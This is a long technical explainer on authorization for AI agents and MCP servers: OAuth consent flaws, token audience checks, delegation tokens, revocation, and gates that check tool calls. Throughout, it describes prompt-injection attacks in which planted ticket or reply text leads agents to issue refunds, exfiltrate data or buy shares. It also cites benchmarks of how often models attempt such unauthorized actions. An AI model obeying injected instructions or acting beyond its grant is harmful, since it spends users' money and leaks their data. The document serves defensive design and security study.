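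The security company Praetorian tested 90 vendors for *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors* and found that 37% had not implemented the external ID correctly. Another 15% displayed the ID as a fixed value, but their servers accepted a changed one. Some vendors were protected anyway because they refused to register the same AWS account twice. The survey is undated, so vendors may have fixed these faults since. Unlike AWS, Praetorian wants vendors to guard the ID like a private key. Secrecy would help if a vendor's form lets customers edit the ID, but it adds little if the vendor's software always picks the right one.

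A vendor that puts a language model in this position must not let the model control the identifier. Ordinary code should take it from the customer's login, as it does with the "sub" claim in a delegation token.

### The consent-cookie attack

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting models to tools and data. An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client in the assistant's software calls them. Suppose the shop keeps its accounts with an outside bookkeeping service. Ben's assistant reaches it through an MCP proxy, a server that passes requests on to someone else's service.

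The assistant gets access through the ordinary OAuth login. It sends Ben's browser to an authorization server with its client ID and a *redirect URI*, the web address where the server should send its response. Ben logs in and approves the request on a consent screen. The server then sends his browser to the redirect URI with a short-lived *authorization code*, which the assistant exchanges for an access token. With a proxy, there are two such logins, one between the assistant and the proxy and one between the proxy and the bookkeeping service.

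Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack that requires four conditions at once:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the bookkeeping service for all its users.
- Any program can register with the proxy and get its own client ID, through a procedure called dynamic client registration.
- The bookkeeping service's authorization server stores Ben's consent in a browser cookie and doesn't ask him again.
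- The proxy doesn't ask Ben to approve each program that registers with it.

Ben has already connected his assistant, so his browser holds the cookie. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Mallory registers a program with the proxy and gives an address on her own server as its redirect URI.
2. She sends Ben a link that starts a login for her program.
3. Ben clicks it, and the proxy forwards his browser to the bookkeeping service under the fixed client ID.
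4. The service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
5. The proxy completes the login and sends an authorization code to Mallory's redirect URI.
6. Mallory trades the code for an access token and can use the bookkeeping service as Ben.

No language model takes part in this attack, so training a model to resist injection doesn't prevent it. PKCE, the one-time secret that OAuth usually uses to protect authorization codes, doesn't help either. It ensures that only the program that started a login can redeem its code, and here Mallory's program started the login. The weakness is that Ben consented to the proxy's client ID, which doesn't identify the program using the proxy.

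The proxy can repair this by keeping its own list of the programs each user has approved and checking it before contacting the bookkeeping service. Ben's list contains his assistant but not Mallory's program, so the proxy shows him its own consent page with the program's name, the permissions it wants and its redirect URI. If the proxy remembers his answer in a cookie, the cookie must apply only to that program's client ID. If it recorded only that Ben had once consented, Mallory's program could use his approval of the assistant to skip the proxy's consent page.

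The proxy must also compare the redirect URI in each login request, character by character, with the one registered for that client ID. This stops a variant of the attack in which Mallory puts the client ID of Ben's approved assistant in the link along with her own address. It wouldn't stop the attack above, because there her address matches the one she registered.

Ben can still approve Mallory's program by mistake on the consent page, because she chooses its name and can copy the assistant's. Only the redirect URI would then show the difference. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested 119 servers that use OAuth with open registration. On 72 of them the consent page did not show the redirect URI, and 114 let an anonymous program register any redirect URI. Of the 81 servers in the sample that logged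 in to another service on the user's behalf, 40 passed routing information such as the return address through the user's browser during that second login. Seven servers accepted an altered return address and would have sent the authorization code to an attacker.

These figures cover only MCP servers with open registration. The researchers could not test other servers and had to leave out 316 that were behind strict company access controls. They also did not test for remembered consent, so it remains unclear how many proxies meet all four conditions.

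### Tokens issued for another service

A connector can also mishandle tokens after a correct login. The simplest connector accepts any token the assistant presents and forwards it unchanged to the bookkeeping service. The protocol's security guide calls this *token passthrough*, and the specification forbids it.

Accepting such tokens is dangerous even if the connector doesn't forward them. Suppose Mallory runs a parcel-tracking MCP server that relies on the same login provider as the bookkeeping connector. Ben's assistant connects to her server and presents a token, which she copies and sends to the connector. The token has a genuine signature and hasn't expired, so if the connector checks nothing else, Mallory can use the connector as Ben.

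Forwarding causes problems for the service that receives the token. The bookkeeping service may rely on the connector having already checked the token, and its logs may attribute the request to the wrong sender. Rate limits can also fail if they depend on which program a token was meant for. Anyone with a stolen token can use the connector as a relay.

The connector should therefore work with two tokens. The assistant sends it a token issued for the connector, and the connector calls the bookkeeping service with a separate token issued for that service. The connector can get the second token by logging in to the bookkeeping service as an OAuth client with Ben's consent, or through token exchange.

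For the first token to be safe, the authorization server has to know which service it is for. An OAuth extension called Resource Indicators (RFC 8707) provides this. The assistant adds a line such as the following both when it starts the login and when it trades the code for a token:

```
resource=https://books-connector.example/mcp
```

The authorization server records that address as the token's audience, and the connector rejects any token with a different one. The token that Mallory copied carries the address of her parcel-tracking server, so it no longer works at the connector. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, clients must send the parameter even to authorization servers that don't support it. MCP servers must not accept or pass on tokens meant for any other recipient.

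However, the parameter binds a token to its audience only if the authorization server supports it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the server doesn't, a connector that follows the rules may have to reject every token it receives, which gives a developer who wants a working product a reason to drop the audience check. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reports that developers still widely omit both the parameter and the check.

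### From open registration to published client documents

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. The revision of 26 March 2025 introduced OAuth and recommended dynamic client registration, since an MCP server can't know in advance every assistant that may want to connect (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The revision of 18 June 2025 required clients to send the resource parameter and servers to check the token's audience (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Authorization is still optional, and these rules apply only to servers that implement it.

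The 25 November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends that programs identify themselves with Client ID Metadata Documents. A program publishes a file with its name and redirect URIs on a website and uses the file's address as its client ID instead of registering. The authorization server fetches the file when the program asks for access. Mallory can't add her redirect URI to the file for Ben's assistant unless she controls that website. The revision also lets a program start with few permissions and request more when a call needs them.

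The Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecated dynamic client registration in favour of these documents on 28 July 2026. Dynamic registration remains available for authorization servers that don't support them, and the consent-cookie attack still works against vulnerable proxies that allow dynamic registration.

The new method doesn't rule out the attack either. Mallory can publish a document on her own website that lists her own redirect URI. If a proxy accepts documents from any website, uses one client ID at the bookkeeping service and has no consent page, she can send Ben the same link as before. The warning in the protocol's security guide mentions only dynamic registration, which seems too narrow. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* allows authorization servers to reject documents from untrusted domains, and a proxy without a consent page would need to do so.

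Published documents also don't fully protect programs on a user's computer. These programs often receive the authorization code at a local address, which a malicious program on the same machine can imitate. The authorization server must therefore show the redirect address and should warn the user if it is local. The server can also become a confused deputy itself, because it fetches a web address that a stranger supplied. Mallory could supply the address of an internal administration page that the server can reach and she can't. The security guide recommends blocking requests to private network addresses.

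Another change in July concerns assistants that connect to many services, each with its own authorization server. A malicious authorization server can try to get the assistant to send it a code that a legitimate one issued. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) revision, authorization servers should include their identifier in each response. Before redeeming the code, the assistant must check any identifier it receives against the one it recorded at the start of the login.

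The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as a shopping cart, now gives the assistant an identifier, which the assistant sends back as an ordinary argument in the next tool call. If the server treats the identifier as proof of ownership, Mallory can open Ana's cart by guessing or copying its identifier. The security guide tells developers to tie each identifier to the user named in the verified token. The wrong identifier can also come from text that the model has read.

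### When the company consents for its employees

An employee whose assistant uses many connectors has to click through many consent screens. Carleton, one of the protocol's maintainers, describes repeated prompts as one of the biggest complaints from companies. On 18 June 2026, Carleton announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that an extension to avoid these prompts was stable, and that Anthropic, Microsoft and the login company Okta were adopting it.

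Ngiam explains why companies couldn't manage this centrally before. Employees log in to most services through their company's *identity provider*, a central login system. But when Ben lets his assistant use the bookkeeping service, he makes an agreement with that service's authorization server, and the identity provider has no part in it. Enterprise-Managed Authorization gives it one, through a credential called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG):

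1. An administrator sets a policy at the identity provider on who may use which assistant with which MCP servers.
2. Ben signs in to his assistant through the identity provider.
3. The assistant asks for access to the bookkeeping connector. If the policy allows it, the identity provider issues an ID-JAG, a signed statement that identifies Ben.
4. The assistant sends the ID-JAG to the connector's authorization server.
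5. That server verifies it, finds Ben's account and issues its own access token, which the assistant uses to call the connector.

The ID-JAG goes to the authorization server, not the connector, so the connector still accepts only tokens issued for it. Atlassian has added the extension to its MCP server and likewise issues its own tokens with limited scopes after validating the company's statement.

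The Model Context Protocol documentation recommends looking up an account such as Ben's by a stable user identifier, and falling back on the e-mail address for accounts that existed before the company adopted the system. But if the shop gives a former employee's address to a new employee, a server that matches by address could connect the new employee to the old account.

Ben no longer sees a consent screen for the connector, so he doesn't learn at that point which program will get access to which data, and he can't refuse. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes individual consent as ideal for consumer products because it gives people control over what can access their data. An employee loses some of that control, for example over private notes in a work account.

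The consent screen may not have protected him much in practice. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, shares South's worry that people approve prompts by reflex. WorkOS lists ten services that Claude supports through the extension. Without the extension, a company whose 1,000 employees use all ten would need 10,000 separate approvals. The administrator's list of approved assistants can also do what the proxy's consent page does, because Mallory's program isn't on the list. But a mistake in one policy now affects up to 1,000 people, and none of them sees a consent screen where they might notice it.

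Automatic connection can also give an agent more tools than its task needs. Under the old system, Ben's assistant couldn't reach the bookkeeping service until he connected it. Now it may be connected as soon as he signs in, even if he only wants a summary of tickets, and Mallory can use her ticket to target one more service. She couldn't reach that service if it weren't connected, although a consent screen wouldn't have blocked her refund call either, because it covers the connection and not each action.

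The extension is still new. Programs have to opt in to it, Okta was the only identity provider that Claude supported at launch, and the IETF has not finished standardizing the ID-JAG.

### How many servers check who is calling

Zhou and colleagues made the broadest measurement of authentication on live MCP servers. They searched two databases of internet-connected machines, FOFA and Shodan, and found 28,715 candidates. Using test connections, they confirmed that 7,973 of these were MCP servers. Two researchers then checked a random 100 by hand and found that all but one were real MCP servers.

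*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) drew on eleven sources and tested 414 servers in July 2026. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) studied published code instead of live servers. It used a language model to sort 5,205 GitHub projects by the credentials mentioned in their README files.

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% no authentication, 30.45% OAuth, 29% static tokens or keys |
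| Padilla | 414 live servers | 91.8% without OAuth |
| Skverer | 5,205 GitHub projects | 53% static credentials, 8.5% OAuth, 26.4% unknown |

Padilla's figure of 91.8% looks far worse than Zhou's, but it includes servers that require a static key, so not all of those servers are open to everyone. In one scan, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools to clients with no credential. Padilla also excluded servers that answered the first connection with an authentication error, as servers that enforce OAuth normally do, so his sample leans towards servers without OAuth.

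The figure from Zhou and colleagues is the better estimate for public servers, though it leaves out those on private company networks. Many of the open servers may be harmless, since most of those the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations. But one let anyone retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses from a company's internal customer database.

Skverer's categories describe the credentials that an MCP server uses to reach other services, whereas the other two studies covered how clients log in to the server itself. His employer, Astrix, sells products for managing such credentials, and the large "unknown" group suggests that the language model often couldn't classify them. Still, it makes sense that static keys are common. Many tools use them because the service behind the tool doesn't support OAuth, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential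 storage plagues MCP* (2025).

A static key does little to weaken the separation between users when one person runs the server for their own account, but on a server with many users it brings back the shop's original problem. Huang and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorization for later calls, no matter who makes them. If the shop's connector did this, the order database would receive the same credential for Mallory's request as for Ben's, even if both had logged in to the connector correctly.

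## Keeping rights from growing when agents delegate to other agents

Suppose the shop replaces its one assistant with several agents. Ben now sends his requests to an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides a task into parts and hands them to other agents. One of these is a payments agent, whose own token lets it look up past payments and issue refunds.

Ben asks for a report on last week's refunds and gives the orchestrator a read-only token. The orchestrator describes part of the job to the payments agent in ordinary text, and a line from one of Mallory's tickets ends up in that text. The payments agent issues a call to refund her 400 euros, and its software attaches the agent's own token. The payment service checks that this token is genuine, unexpired and valid for refunds, then pays. It never receives Ben's token, so it can't check the refund against his read-only limit.

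*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), treats such handovers as a confused-deputy problem between agents. Language models are especially prone to it, according to the report, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. In a variant, an agent that lacks a permission starts a new agent that has it.

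### The subset rule over three handovers

The usual remedy is *attenuation*, the rule that rights may shrink but never grow when one agent passes them to another. If C_i is the set of permitted operations after i handovers, each handover must satisfy

C_{i+1} ⊆ C_i

Suppose Ben's report passes through four agents:

| Set | Holder | Permitted operations |
|---|---|---|
| C_0 | orchestrator | read tickets, read orders, read payments |
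| C_1 | reporting agent | read orders, read payments |
| C_2 | payments agent | read payments |
| C_3 | export agent | read last week's payments |

C_0 doesn't include refunds, so no later set can include them. If the payment service allows only calls that are in both C_2 and the payments agent's own rights, it refuses Mallory's refund. A right that one agent drops can't reappear later in the chain, so if the export agent needs a delivery date, it has to ask the reporting agent, which can still read orders.

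*AgentCap* rejects any handover that would add rights. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents from different organisations, instead intersects the new rights with the existing ones, so the result is always a subset of the existing rights.

The rule also lets an agent pass on all of its permissions, so a system still needs a way to choose a smaller set. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses a trained text encoder to infer permissions from the wording of a request. If the encoder infers more permissions than the task needs, the tokens grant those too.

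### Recording earlier agents in a delegation token

The delegation tokens from token exchange can record a chain by placing one "act" claim inside another:

```
"sub": "employee:ben",
"act": {
  "sub": "agent:payments",
  "act": { "sub": "agent:orchestrator" }
},
"scope": "payments.read"
```

The outer "act" claim identifies the current agent, and the inner one identifies the agent before it, the orchestrator. Of the two, services consider only the current agent when deciding whether to allow a request, so the orchestrator's entry is only a record.

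Nested claims in an exchanged token can list the agents involved, so *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, goes too far when it says that token exchange leaves no record of the original authorization chain. But these claims don't show which rights each agent passed on, and the agents don't sign them. The payment service therefore has to trust the authorization server to have enforced the subset rule.

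Each handover also needs a network request to that server, and *CAPMAS* criticizes this as slow. *AIP* points out that a service can't verify another company's tokens unless the two companies have arranged it beforehand.

### Tokens that any holder can narrow

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) described a token whose permissions agents can narrow without contacting a server. Any holder of a macaroon can add restrictions, called *caveats*, and no later holder can remove them. The construction uses HMAC, which turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

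For Ben's report, the chain of codes works like this:

1. The payment service has a secret root key K. It picks a random identifier N, computes s_0 = HMAC(K, N), and gives N and s_0 to the orchestrator.
2. The orchestrator adds the caveat "operation = read" and computes s_1 = HMAC(s_0, "operation = read"). It sends N, the caveat and s_1 to the payments agent, but not s_0.
3. The payments agent adds "date ≥ 2026-09-28" and computes s_2 = HMAC(s_1, "date ≥ 2026-09-28"). It sends N, both caveats and s_2 to the export agent.
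4. The export agent attaches all of this to its request. The payment service looks up K, recomputes the three codes and compares the last one with s_2. If they match, it checks the request against both caveats.

To remove the date limit, the export agent would need s_1, which it can't calculate from s_2. Adding "operation = refund" wouldn't help, because every caveat must hold and no request can be both a read and a refund.

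The verification code in *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, a post by the hosting company Fly.io, is about ten lines long, but only a service with the root key can run it, so the order database would need a separate macaroon. Macaroons are also bearer tokens, so an orchestrator that forwards s_0 without adding a caveat passes on all its rights.

Biscuit tokens use public-key signatures instead. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes them as signed blocks, with permissions and checks written in a small logic language. Any service with the issuer's public key can verify them without contacting the issuer. *AgentCap* also uses a chain of signatures, one for each handover, and restricts which types of agent may delegate to which, and how many times.

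Macaroons and Biscuit are not easy to adopt through ordinary login systems. Kolhe (2026), in *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, reports that no major identity provider supports them natively. Kolhe works for Okta, one of those providers.

### One token for one transaction

A company can also fix the details of a request when it enters the company's systems. *Transaction Tokens*, an IETF draft (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), describes a gateway that exchanges the caller's access token for a signed transaction token containing the user, the purpose, a transaction number and details that stay the same throughout. If Ben asks for a 40-euro refund on order 5208, the token can contain that order number and amount. Every internal service receives the same token, so an agent handling the request can't change 40 euros to 400 without invalidating the signature.

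Because the token doesn't change, delegation can't add rights, but it doesn't remove any. A transaction token, like a refund token that names an order and an amount, protects Ben only if Mallory didn't supply the details in it.

Transaction tokens work only inside one *trust domain*, a group of systems under common security policies, and each domain has one token service. *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Fletcher, Kasselman and O'Dell, 2026) proposes exchanging the token for a grant that can cross into another domain. The IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, another draft, adds the "act" claim to identify the agent.

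### What each kind of token costs

| Token | Who can verify it offline | Growth per handover | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested "act" claims | Services with the server's public key | One entry | Server refuses new exchanges; existing tokens last until they expire |
| Macaroon | Only services with the root key | Text of the caveat | Expiry, or fresh proof from a revocation service |
| Chain of signatures | Services with the issuer's public key | One block and one signature | Expiry, or a lookup for each handover, as in *AgentCap* |
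| Transaction token | Services in the trust domain | None | Usually expiry within minutes |

A macaroon's size depends almost entirely on its caveats, because it contains only the last authentication code, which Birgisson and colleagues suggest shortening to 16 bytes. A common type of public-key signature takes 64 bytes, so a chain of ten signed handovers needs 640 bytes for signatures alone, which is small for most web services.

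Revocation is harder to combine with offline checking, because an offline check can't detect that Ben has just cancelled the task. The shop can require fresh proof that the grant is still active, but then the agent has to make a network request again. Otherwise the shop has to rely on the token expiring, and a transaction token may outlast the access token behind it if the token service's policy allows that.

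### When an agent also has rights of its own

None of these tokens prevents Mallory's 400-euro refund if the payments agent can still use its own token instead. Even a perfectly narrowed macaroon for Ben's report has no effect if the agent doesn't use it.

Gallo (2026) formalizes this gap in *Proof-of-Continuity*. A check that tests only whether the agent holds a right must give the same answer for two refund calls, even if one came from a request for refunds and the other from a request for a report. Gallo therefore requires every step to satisfy the subset rule and to carry proof of which earlier step caused it. A refund caused by Ben's report would then need to be in C_0.

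Under this model, agents can still act for themselves. Hardy's compiler could write its own statistics because writing them wasn't the customer's action. A payment gateway could move money that the customer can't move directly, if the customer had the right to trigger the payment.

Gallo proves that a system can't have all three of the following properties:

- Its checks ignore which request caused an action.
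- Its agents may hold rights separate from the requester's.
- No request can cause an agent to use a right that the requester lacked.

Gallo gives up the first and says giving up the second is impractical. But the shop could reasonably give up the second for a payments agent that pays only on request. That agent would have no standing right to refund and would need a suitable grant for each task.

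The proof that confused deputies are impossible holds almost by definition, because the model counts an action as valid only if the original grant covers it. Gallo leaves open how to build the causal proof, how to revoke a chain, and how to handle chains that branch or merge. An agent might also misclassify an action caused by a request as its own. This is a serious gap for language models, because if Mallory's text can persuade the payments agent to issue a refund, it might also persuade the agent to record the refund as its own routine work.

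*Delegation Without Trust* tests a design in which agents have only the rights delegated to them. A *broker*, a program between the agents and their tools, issues a narrower, short-lived token at every handover and binds it to the receiving agent's identity. It also checks each tool call.

The popular agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the paper's eight requirements by default. These requirements include narrowing rights, revoking them and running checks outside the model. The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent but only inspected the code of the other two. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules met some requirements but didn't narrow rights at each handover. Some of these grades are debatable. For example, the paper rates the protocol's revocation as partial in one table and absent in another.

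In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions with the broker and all 8,100 with an ordinary shared token. Both results largely follow from the setup, since the shared token covered everything and the broker's token covered only the subtask. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens in a test, but it accepted a stolen token when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. The experiments used no live model, the code isn't public, and both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

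### Limiting the data and where it can go

A right to send messages does little to limit which data an agent may send, or to whom. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) adds both limits to the grant. Each grant specifies a holder, a purpose, data labels, operations, permitted destinations and a delegation depth. When an agent delegates, the purpose, labels, operations and destinations must stay the same or narrow. Each delegation must also lower the depth, and an agent at depth zero can't delegate.

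In their example, an orchestrator summarizes a confidential contract and delegates the formatting to another agent. The contract contains a malicious instruction for the formatting agent to send parts of it to an outside web address. That agent's grant only lets it transform the text and return it to the user, so the monitor, a program outside the model, blocks the transmission. The monitor also blocks the creation of another agent with access to that address.

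The researchers tested 45 attacks on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen proposed the attacker's action in 42 cases and Llama in 44, and the monitor blocked every one. But every attack went beyond the grant or used a revoked one, so any correct implementation would have blocked them. In longer conversations with Qwen, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it. All nine leaks came from a code-review task whose legitimate output was a publicly visible comment.

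In another test of complete workflows, DelegateGuard and a plain list of permitted destinations each reduced leaks from 73% to 20%. In ten other cases, the list allowed the agent's action and DelegateGuard blocked it. Five involved acting after the user had cancelled the task, and five involved sending the wrong data to a permitted destination.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this kind of monitor cannot prevent the code-review leaks if it ignores message content, because it must then treat a harmless public comment the same as one containing a secret. A filter that searched for the secret stopped every leak in one test but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

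The monitor also depends on a correct initial grant. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside address to it, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. They say that agents can't remove data labels, but their prototype accepts the labels an agent declares, and some of their attacks exploited this.

### A valid chain and an unwanted payment

Attenuation, like the intersection rule, can't block a bad refund that falls within Ben's request. If he asks the orchestrator to refund the justified tickets, up to 40 euros each, Mallory can falsely claim that her parcel never arrived and add a line telling the agents to skip the delivery check. The payments agent then refunds her 40 euros. Every signature is genuine and the logs trace the refund to Ben, but proof that he allowed refunds of this size doesn't show that he wanted this one.

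*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore distinguishes the record of who passed authority to whom from the record of where the content behind an action came from. Mallory's line appears only in the content record, so a check on the chain of authority misses it.

Malicious instructions can also travel back up the chain. Kolhe describes a demonstration by the security group Unit 42 in which a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news. The reply contained hidden instructions, and the assistant bought ten shares without the user seeing the order. Because the assistant made the purchase, it needed a grant that allowed it only to fetch news for that task. Kolhe uses the example to argue for narrower tokens for the research agent, but by his own account of the attack, those wouldn't have prevented the purchase.

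Delegation can lead to unwanted actions even without an attacker. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a chatbot to arrange a trip. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without the departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues recommend using forms with required fields for such handovers, so that agents ask for missing details instead of guessing.

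### When the user cancels halfway through

If Ben loses his right to issue refunds while the agents are working, a check at the start of the task no longer protects the shop. Reid and colleagues want agents to recheck authorization at every privileged action and revocation to interrupt work in progress. When a grant is cancelled, DelegateGuard also revokes every grant derived from it.

Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* why this may still not be enough. In their example, adapted here to the shop, one agent queues a refund request and the payment service reserves the money before Ben cancels. The orchestrator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes its token and exits. Another program then takes the request from the queue and completes the refund.

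They propose numbering each version of a grant. When someone cancels a grant, a central record retires its number, and each service installs a *fence*, a rule that refuses new actions under that number. The system then has to account for every message still in transit. If it can't, it reports the result as indeterminate, never as a successful stop. An agent that also works for a colleague of Ben's can continue, but only after it explicitly switches to the colleague's grant.

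In the simulations, late actions went through when the system only cancelled the task or when it retired the grant without installing fences. With fences, the services rejected them, even after a restart. The tests used no real outside services. The method can't certify a service that offers neither a fence nor a reliable way to establish what is still pending, and it doesn't undo payments a service has already accepted.

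Common tools offer much less. *Airlock* (2026) found that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, lets operators cancel tasks only one at a time and doesn't guarantee that cancelling works. CrewAI has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and iterations. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested frameworks that can pause an action for human approval. In all four designs, another action running alongside the paused one could still take effect before anyone had a chance to respond. When cancelled, the same tool stopped cleanly in one mode of Python but kept running under Node.js, which runs JavaScript.

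Agents can also keep running after the orchestrator that started them has stopped. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator shut down its sub-agents when it shuts down. A crashed orchestrator can't do this, so they also recommend limits on how long agents run, how many run at once and how many calls they make. Five-minute tokens also help if the authorization server refuses to renew them once the orchestrator's grant has ended. But a refund already in the queue could still go through unless the payment service checks the grant again before paying.

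## Checking each tool call before it runs

A payment service that rechecks Ben's grant just before it pays doesn't have to trust the orchestrator or rely on the token being recent. Some engineers propose putting a similar check, an *authorization gate*, in front of every tool an agent can use. The gate is code outside the model that allows or denies each tool call before it runs. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described the underlying principle, *complete mediation*, which requires a system to check every use of authority when it happens, because a check at login or startup can't cover later uses.

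### The model as an untrusted parser

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) makes the most forceful case for the gate. The paper treats the model as an untrusted parser, which is code that turns raw text into structured data. The model is untrusted because an attacker may have written the text that it turns into a tool name and arguments. Its output can therefore propose a refund but can't authorize one, just as the code that reads a web shop's order form doesn't decide whether the customer may have a discount.

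This holds regardless of why the model proposed the refund. Mallory may have injected an instruction, or someone may have tampered with the model's weights so that a trigger phrase produces the call. Nobody can yet reliably detect such a backdoor, but the gate doesn't depend on detecting it, because it applies the same policy to the call in either case.

Tool exposure, the choice of which tools the model can call at all, is only a partial control, though developers can mistake it for a gate. The paper calls it "capability gating", a term unrelated to Hardy's capabilities. The schema, which specifies the type of each argument, is also a partial control. If the refund tool expects an account number and an amount, the schema rejects an amount written in words but accepts Mallory's account number, because it is in the correct format. To reject that number, the software has to compare it with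 a list of accounts that may receive money.

A check can also fail by covering only some of the values in a tool call. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) describes such a flaw in a web-request tool for Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents. Operators could restrict a credential to approved hostnames, but the model could also choose a proxy for the request, and the hostname list didn't cover the proxy.

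### Mallory's refund at the gate

Mellafe Zuvic built a gate called ScopeGate, which contains no language model. It receives a proposed call, some trusted context and a policy, and it denies the call at the first stage that fails:

1. *Scope:* the policy must list the tool.
2. *Authorization:* for every argument that the policy restricts, the value must be in the allowed set.
3. *Money ceiling:* if the tool moves money, the amount a must be a finite number with 0 ≤ a ≤ ceiling.
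4. *Protection against repeats:* if the policy requires an idempotency key, the trusted context must contain one. This is an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request and pay only once.
5. *Default denial:* only a call that has passed every stage runs, and any error along the way counts as a denial.

Suppose the shop allows refunds of at most 50 euros, and only to the card that paid for the order. In the ticket, Mallory tells the assistant to send 400 euros to a new account. If Ben has asked for a summary, the policy for that task lists only the tool for reading tickets, so the refund fails at the first stage. If he has asked the assistant to handle the tickets, the policy lists the refund tool, and the call fails at the second stage because the new account isn't in the allowed set.

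Mallory can rewrite the ticket to ask for a refund of 400 euros to her original card. The gate rejects that call because the amount is over the money ceiling. If she asks for 40 euros instead, the amount is under the ceiling, the software supplies an idempotency key, and the gate allows the refund whether or not she deserves it.

The published algorithm checks only the arguments that the policy mentions, so any argument the policy omits by mistake passes unchecked. It also checks each argument separately, so a policy that listed all customers' card numbers could not express the rule that a refund must go to the card used for that order. The repeat check confirms only that a key is present. If the software creates a new key for each call, the payment service will treat two identical refunds as separate requests.

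The algorithm doesn't look up the requester either. To stop Mallory from reading Ana's order, the shop would have to load a different policy for each customer, or leave that check to the order service and its delegation token.

### What the audit and the tests found

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, fixing the exact versions so that others can inspect the same lines. He found that none of the frameworks, by default, checks the concrete argument values of a tool call before the tool runs and refuses the call unless a policy allows it.

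LangChain and LangGraph find the tool by name, usually check the form of the arguments, and run it. Developers can add human approval, but it is off by default. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the kinds of action and the permissions of the underlying key, but it forwards amounts, customers and redirect addresses as the model wrote them. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote MCP server, which may add checks. Mellafe Zuvic calls the result a gap in the defaults and doesn't claim a vulnerability, since developers can add their own checks.

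To demonstrate the gap, he ran real LangChain tools against a simulated merchant, using a fixed model output that contained a call to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change, but ScopeGate denied the same call because the attacker's account wasn't in the verified set.

The gap matters only if models make such calls. In a companion benchmark of 27 models, 12 cheaper models suited to high-volume work attempted the unauthorized action in 60.3% of trials on average, and 15 flagship models did so in 18.9%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for gemini-3.1-pro-preview to 100% for the small model gpt-4o-mini, and some flagships also had high rates. The paper gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups. The trials recorded attempts in a sandbox, so the rates measure how often a gate would be needed, not how often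 attackers succeed.

Attempts also depend on the wording of the injection. The benchmark compared a crude instruction with one that presented the same action as a necessary part of the user's task:

| Model | Crude instruction | Presented as part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| glm-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 0% | 57.1% |
| mistral-large | 2.7% | 45.9% |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 32% | 52% |
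| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 24% | 4% |

The increase for Latam-GPT in English could be chance. The drop in Spanish might reflect real resistance, or it might come from the compressed version of the model and the text format it had to use for tool calls.

To test the gate itself, Mellafe Zuvic wrote 48 fixed attempts to bypass it, including lookalike characters, invisible spaces, altered tool names and strange amounts. ScopeGate denied all 48. An earlier version had let through an amount of NaN ("not a number") because it checked only whether the amount was above the ceiling, and comparing NaN with a ceiling always returns false. The current version accepts only amounts inside the permitted range, so it rejects NaN.

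He also had a model, GLM-5.2, attack the gate for 40 rounds and gave the model the reason for each denial. The gate denied all 29 unauthorized attempts. Nine other outputs were malformed, and two were harmless calls that the gate allowed.

These zeros are less impressive than they look, because the gate will deny any account outside the allowed set, however persuasive the attacker is and however many times they try. The tests are useful mainly for finding programming errors, such as the one with NaN. They don't show whether a company can write a policy that fits its work.

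The evidence on that is thin. The gate denied none of the ten harmless calls that two models made between them, but with so few calls, the true rate of wrongful denials could still be as high as about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The paper's only author also built the gate and the test set. The comparison of wordings uses only one way of delivering the injection and only single-turn conversations.

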